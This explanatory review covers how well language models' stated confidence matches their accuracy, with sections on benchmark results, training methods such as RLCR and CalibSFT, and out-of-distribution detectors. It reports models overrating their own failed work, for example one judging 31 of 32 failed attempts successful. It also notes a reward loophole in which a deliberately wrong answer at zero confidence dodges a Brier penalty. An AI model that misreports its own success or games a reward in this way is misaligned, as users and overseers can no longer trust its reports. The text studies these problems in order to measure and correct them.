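*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions were divided equally among four groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Brier scores ranged from a best of 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to a worst of 0.367,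 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the ranking needs a correction. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would score accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Subtracting a model's actual score from that figure shows how much it improved its score by varying its confidence. The last two columns below apply this to the published averages.

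| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Score if it always stated its accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
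| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shares first place largely because it answers more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence lowers its Brier score about twice as much as Gemini's does (lower is better). GPT-5 Nano ranks sixth by Brier score and second by this improvement, but its result is less certain because it refused 18.7% of the questions. The results table counts only the answers it gave, whereas the paper's method scores each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence did not improve its score, and Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence levels were either near 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

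ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline on questions like these. That baseline is one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute for each. The two leading models beat the volunteer by 0.002, much less than the 0.006 and 0.012 by which their own scores typically varied between runs. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE and the largest improvement in the table. A second volunteer might have done much better or worse, so the test does not show how the models compare with people in general.

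Two other claims in the paper, about model size and reasoning effort, hold up only in part. Larger Claude and Gemini models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting scored 0.141, worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its score to 0.117. The high setting scored 0.121, which is close enough to the standard setting's score that the difference could be chance.

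On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence and prefer it to overconfidence. The wrong options may also have been easier to rule out than the question-writer intended, though the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right. In either case, reporting 25% is sensible when a model has identified no reason to favor any option, and its measured calibration suffers because the options contained clues to the answer.

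### Predicting success on terminal tasks

Assistants increasingly work as agents that carry out many steps before anyone checks the result. Users therefore need to know how confident an assistant is before it starts, when they can still choose a stronger model or do the job themselves. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured three open models' confidence before starting a task in October 2026. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a server or repair a program. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and the other two, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 9 billion each.

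Each model read a task description and estimated its probability of success without using the computer. The researchers averaged five such estimates per task and compared them with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. The tasks were the 100 in TBLite and the 89 in the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | TBLite success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 success rate | Overconfidence (points) |
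|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models were overconfident on both sets, and the weakest was the most overconfident. Adding the columns suggests that Qwen3.5-9B predicted slightly more success than Tmax-9B on each set, although it succeeded less often. A single prediction can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. On one task, about authentication for a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

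The hard-easy effect was much weaker here than on LifeEval. Success rates fell by 10 to 24 points from the easier set to the harder one, but overconfidence grew by only 2 to 3 points, because the models' predictions fell by most of that amount too. The predictions distinguished less well between individual tasks than between the two sets. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 and 0.40 for the smaller models. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.24 to 0.25 for the others, although this requires knowing that rate beforehand.

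Looking at finished work reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 logged attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task and had it score them. The attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for an attempt picked at random and 85.0% for one picked by a perfect judge. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, its top choice succeeded 54.2% of the time. On one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

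These results come from one large open model and two small ones, so they don't show how well the leading closed models would predict their own success. Since GLM-5.2's results differed from those of the small models, the closed models' results may differ too.

### Predicting success on open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reports a harder version of this test on a leading closed model. It examines how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted its success on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to the study of shapes. On 12 August the researchers had the model list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and state a probability for each. The same family of models then worked on all 100 until 1 September,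 with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel.

The researchers removed 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved when the model stated its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while preparing the list. Three lacked a clear true-or-false statement. The last two were worded so loosely that the model could answer them without solving the intended problem. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation hold for any function.

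The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 18.5%). Its mean stated probability of success was 61.7%, and at that rate it would have solved about 54.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

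The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Stating 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and stating 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. The probabilities still gave some information about which conjectures the model would solve, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

A common cause of failure was treating a promising first step as a proof. The model estimated an 85% chance of success on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but did not prove that they hold.

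The study's design somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. The model could list only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, so a success rate of 10.3% guaranteed a gap of about 40 points or more. Being asked for 100 conjectures may also have led it to include doubtful ones, and nearly half of its probabilities fall between 50% and 59%. If a model's estimates contain errors, choosing problems with high estimates also selects ones it has overestimated, so regression to the mean would widen the gap further. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a model's confidence on problems it recommends for itself than on problems someone else assigns.

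The AUROC of 0.714 is also less reliable evidence of discrimination than it appears, because it rests on only nine successes and has a standard error of about 0.1. Several of the solutions are related. One argument settled two conjectures about magnetic fields, and three other solutions shared a method. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the promising ones received more, that alone could have made the high probabilities look informative. The AUROC was 0.730 among the lesser-known conjectures but 0.167 among the better-known ones, where the model's only success was on a problem it had rated at 50%.

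The successes are better supported, because the researchers wrote each solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. However, some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

### What developers report

Developers make their own claims about how often newer models give wrong answers or abstain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes calibration in its definition of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to the card, calibration there means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This is a looser standard than requiring stated probabilities to match accuracy. The card covers tests for invented facts, hallucinations about the model's input, and resistance to false premises and pressure. The guide reports that Mythos Preview had the best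 results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty metric, but this ranking does not show how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Newer models do not always abstain more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, also from 2026, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Users might prefer the newer model if they check every answer, and the older one if they act on answers without checking them.

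A net score alone does not show that choice. If each right answer adds a point, each wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero, a model could score 50 out of 100 with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, or with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions. The second model would be much safer to rely on without checking. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 3 November 2026) reported that, according to benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. A model can hallucinate rarely because it knows more or because it declines more questions, so a reader also needs to know how many questions it answered.

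In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* described GPT-6 Astra's factuality as state of the art. Factuality is how often a model's statements are true, so a model could improve on it while becoming more overconfident about its remaining errors. Developers' figures can also change after a release. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

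Accuracy on the hardest tests has risen enough to make a model's confidence more important there. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. About one answer in four is still wrong, and few users could recognise the errors at that level. They would depend on the model's confidence to know which answers to check, and an accuracy score doesn't measure how reliable that confidence is.

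## Can models be trained to report honest confidence?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy if the reward favours an honest number. The improvement is largest on the kind of question used in training. Stated confidence usually becomes more accurate on other kinds too, but calibration errors of around 0.2 or more are still common there.

### Making "I don't know" worth something

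A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" encourages even wild guesses, as does a reward for correctness alone. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

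Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that hallucination persists because developers use accuracy scores to choose between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

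Their remedy is to announce a threshold $t$ in the question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9. The 80% answer now loses a full point on average, while a 95% answer gains half a point.

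Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use, since a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit can do more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses freely will outscore a cautious one only when the penalty is small. If the penalty is stated, one model could do well with both small and large penalties by adjusting how often it abstains, without having to write a probability.

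Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. It also helped at a penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

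The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models therefore remained overconfident even when the prompt stated the rule. The experiment did not train any model under the rule.

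### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

A threshold rewards a good decision about whether to answer. To reward the confidence itself, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

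$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% confidence and 0.20 by reporting certainty. The PPO-C correction of Leng and colleagues lacks this property.

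The Brier penalty would not work alone, because a model could avoid it completely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, whereas an honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but only for some scoring rules. If the log loss replaced the Brier penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Giving correctness more weight would only confine the problem to less likely answers, because the log loss has no upper limit.

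Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the questions would vary in uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

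The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone. It also includes a classifier, a separate model of the same size that learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The new tasks are six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
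|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone had an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the new tasks, and its AUROC was at chance. A model that reported near-certainty for every answer would produce these figures. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination but lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA. On the new tasks, its AUROC barely fell. Its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, though still about half that of the pretrained model.

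A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, with almost no change in accuracy. On five sets of other questions, the ECE dropped from 0.49 to 0.25 and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60, while accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.9%. The separate classifier ranked the mathematics answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its AUROC on the other questions was only 0.55.

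Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote fewer than half as many tokens. But on the new tasks, its ECE without the analysis was 0.26, no better than the classifier's 0.24.

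Damani and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If several answers to a question contradict one another, a coherent model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other question sets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that could not all be true.

### When a model hardly ever writes a low number

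Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of values a model writes before this training its confidence prior. They gave a set of mathematics problems to three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and sampled ten replies per question. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%. Most stated one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

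Such a prior slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it and $J$ the average reward over all values. Training changes the logit $\eta_i$ of that value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on one kind of question, but writes 95% as its confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other. The average Brier reward is much higher for writing 30% (−0.21) than for writing 95% (−0.63), but the gradient towards 30% is only 0.004 because the model so rarely writes it. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. If it writes 30% only once in 100 replies, there is a 72% chance that none would contain 30% in a sample of 32 replies to a question, the number Damani and colleagues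 used.

The formula treats each situation separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them and can apply what it learns from one question to another. The formula therefore explains why learning is slow more than it proves that learning must fail, and the results fit this interpretation. Although Qwen3-8B's AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, it was 0.824 on eight mathematics test sets afterwards, compared with 0.719 for the original model. The trained model was still poor at recognising hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the test set MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

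Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the right replies get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The targets still average 0.4, which is the honest confidence for the question as a whole.

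The model usually solves a question either every time or never, so 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws equal numbers of replies for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
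|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other confidence-training methods. In every case, starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination, on mathematics and on the new tasks, which were eight sets of general questions. On the new tasks, the ECE fell by between 0.05 and 0.31, but the AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy rose by a little over one point on average. CalibSFT also helped when the model expressed confidence as a digit from 0 to 9 or as "low", "medium" or "high", and when the researchers used Gemma4-E2B instead of Qwen.

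Because of its halfway targets, CalibSFT alone teaches a model some underconfidence about right replies it could recognise. In the example, the model would still learn to give them 70%. A proper scoring rule in the later stage can correct this, which may be one reason the combination does better than either part. Both this study and Damani and colleagues' used small open models, so the size of the gain for a leading assistant is unknown.

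### Temperature scaling

Cheaper repairs either adjust the confidence and leave the model alone, or fine-tune the model without reinforcement learning. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested both kinds on earlier language models. Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues made to image classifiers in 2017, leaves the model alone. The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out answers with known marks. For a single confidence $c$, the corrected value is

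$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% and one of 60% becomes 55%. Because the correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence, it can improve calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A single temperature also cannot fix every level of confidence. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the overconfident 90% group to its actual accuracy of 80%, but would also lower the well-calibrated 60% group to 56%. The ECE would fall from 0.06 to about 0.015.

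A temperature fitted to one task may not suit another. The assistants that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on science trivia but overconfident on logic problems, so a temperature fitted to the trivia would raise their confidence and worsen their overconfidence on logic. Adjusting the temperature largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, but it removed at most a third of the calibration error in the assistants that Tian and colleagues tested.

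The method suits a model whose confidence ranks answers well but is too high or too low overall. Meyer and colleagues found such a case when they asked DeepSeek Flash, after each trivia answer, for the probability that the answer was true. The stated probabilities averaged 78%, but 91% of the answers were right, so the ECE was 0.133 even though the AUROC was 0.920. When the same model wrote its confidence alongside its answers, the ECE was only 0.029 and the confidence needed little correction.

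### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Fine-tuning can change how a model ranks its answers by confidence, as well as its overall level of confidence. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes a method called calibration-tuning. The developer collects the model's own answers, marks each one right or wrong, and trains the model on the questions, answers and marks. A program can mark multiple-choice answers by matching text. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo to mark open-ended answers because it can accept "NYC" for "New York City" and reject "a bank run" when the right answer is a run on foot.

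Later experiments with the same basic idea suggest that it works well on familiar tasks and less well on others. After training on graded mathematics answers, Damani and colleagues' classifier ranked mathematics answers well, but it ranked answers to other questions little better than chance, and its ECE on them was 0.33. On new tasks, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved Qwen3-8B's ECE but lowered its AUROC. A model trained on graded answers thus seems to learn a more realistic overall level of confidence, which partly carries over to new tasks, but much of what it learns about which answers are wrong is specific to the training questions.

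The marks themselves can be wrong, and marking a correct answer wrong teaches the model to doubt it. The answer key in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam singles titles instead of eight. Meyer and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. It marked 20 as contradicted, and a manual check overturned 15 of those labels. Damani and colleagues found that marking errors could make training unstable, so they kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark almost perfectly.

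## How does an out-of-distribution detector work on a language model?

Even models trained to report their confidence honestly were much less well calibrated on kinds of question their training had not covered. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to recognise such inputs, using either the probabilities a language model assigns to a text's tokens or the model's activations. The builder first has to choose a reference distribution to compare inputs against.

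### Unlike what?

An assistant has three natural reference distributions. The first is its pretraining text, which is so vast that few ordinary requests are unlike all of it. Developers usually don't disclose this text, so outsiders can only approximate its distribution through the pretrained model's probabilities. The text still has gaps, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that rare cases and domain shifts can lead even extremely large models to make confident errors.

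The assistant-training data is much smaller, and developers used it to teach the model how to behave. The third reference is the set of uses an operator intends. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use this reference for agents that each handle one kind of task. A request outside an agent's scope counts as OOD, and the system should reject it or pass it to another agent.

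Suppose a Kenyan bank runs an assistant whose assistant training was almost entirely in English. Four requests would then compare with the three references as follows:

| Request | Pretraining text | Assistant training | Bank's intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check a balance, in Swahili | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| How to bake bread, in English | Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
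| How to bake bread, in Swahili | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| A string of random characters | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

Whether a detector flags an input also depends on how it represents text. A multilingual model may give a Swahili question much the same activations as its English translation, in which case the change of language will barely affect a detector that uses those activations. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to safe English text and report consistent results in more than 14 languages. However, their general protocol takes the harmful examples from each benchmark and the safe ones from their own corpus, so detecting harmful Swahili text would not show that the detector accepts harmless Swahili questions.

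### Why a likely text can still be unfamiliar

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of $T$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If a model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. Flagging texts with high perplexity as out-of-distribution often fails. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and measured the perplexity of its summaries. Perplexity distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

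The same problem appeared earlier in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.389 to encode pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the unfamiliar pictures as more likely. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the difference about 3,300 bits per image.

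A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts because far more sequences contain around ten tails. Low perplexity can likewise mean that a text is unusually simple or repetitive.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs that are either too surprising or not surprising enough. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test computes

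$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p(x_m) - H\,\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average surprise on the training data, and flags the batch if the result is too large. For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 per flip and a run of heads averages only 0.105, so the test can flag the run as abnormally predictable. The test also works on a single input, with $M$ equal to 1. It misses unfamiliar inputs whose average surprise happens to be normal, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that its success on the same pair of image sets varied drastically with the type of model.

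The same idea has a geometric form. Suppose data follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each. The squared distance from the mean is a sum of $d$ squared deviations, each averaging $\sigma^2$, so most points lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $d$ = 1,024 and $\sigma$ = 1, that distance is 32 and typically varies by only 0.7, so nearly all the data lie in a thin shell. The density is highest at the mean, but almost no points fall there because the region around it has so little volume. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in 10,000 safe texts, each converted to a vector of 1,024 numbers. A vector unusually close to the mean would be as atypical as one far outside the shell.

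### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A likelihood ratio corrects perplexity by asking whether a text is likelier than usual for text in general. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on the reference data and computed

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

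A high ratio means that fine-tuning made the text less likely, which suggests that the text is unlike the reference data. If we knew the true distributions of familiar and unfamiliar texts, their ratio would give the best possible test, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar texts, so the pretrained model stands in for it.

Suppose the reference data are legal documents. A long contract has a log-probability of −2,000 under the pretrained model and −1,700 after fine-tuning, while a short greeting has −20 and −25. Judged by raw likelihood, the greeting seems far more familiar than the contract under either model. The logarithm of the ratio of the pretrained likelihood to the fine-tuned likelihood is −300 for the contract and +5 for the greeting, which correctly ranks the greeting as less familiar.

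The correction matters most when texts differ in length. Zhang and colleagues used posts to online discussion groups (the 20 Newsgroups dataset) as the reference and sentences from film reviews as the outliers. Likelihood under the pretrained Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.008, because the film-review sentences were much shorter and so the model almost always gave them a higher likelihood. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

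The ratio relies on outliers being ordinary language, which the pretrained model can predict reasonably well. It did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings (AUROC 0.866 against 0.960), but much better on one collection of spam emails (0.991 against 0.721).

Short questions are also difficult because they contain few tokens to compare. With a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.214 for telling general questions from mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues then had the specialised model answer first. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated with percentages of states and answered 30. The ratio for the answer, conditional on the question, raised the AUROC to 0.739. But for a legal model tested on the same general questions, that ratio scored 0.392,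 while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.908. An operator would need examples of outliers to find out which ratio works.

### Mahalanobis distance

Detectors based on activations look at a text's position among reference texts instead of its probability. The developer runs reference examples through the model, takes one activation vector from each, and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary and move together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $x$ is

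$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Take two activations with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary terms, at a squared distance of 8. For unit variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$D^2(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This gives 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, for (2, 2) and 15.2 / 0.19, or 80, for (2, −2). The activations usually rise and fall together, so a point where one is high and the other low is much more unusual. The reference data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the two activations are equal and only 0.1 across it. Each point has a squared length of 8, and dividing that by the variance in the point's direction gives the same two distances.

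Ren and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text. With their summarisation model, the AUROC on input texts was 0.651 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.974 for Reddit stories. They then used a relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the reference data minus the distance to a broad background corpus of web text. The score is negative when a text is closer to the reference data than to the background. This method raised the AUROC for the CNN and Daily Mail articles to 0.828.

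Bai and colleagues (2022) used a simpler version that needs no background corpus:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variance of each activation but sets the correlations to zero. The subtracted term measures how extreme the activations are individually, so the difference reflects unusual combinations. In the example, the subtracted term is 8 for both points, which leaves scores of about −3.8 for (2, 2) and 72 for (2, −2).

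The subtraction can make an extreme point look familiar. The point (20, 20) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 421, but subtracting 800 gives it a score of −379, so it looks more familiar than the mean, which scores 0. The simplified version is therefore good at finding odd combinations but can miss a vector that is far from the mean in a direction where the reference data vary a lot.

A detector that averages a text's token vectors before measuring distance can miss an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. A familiar text has token vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

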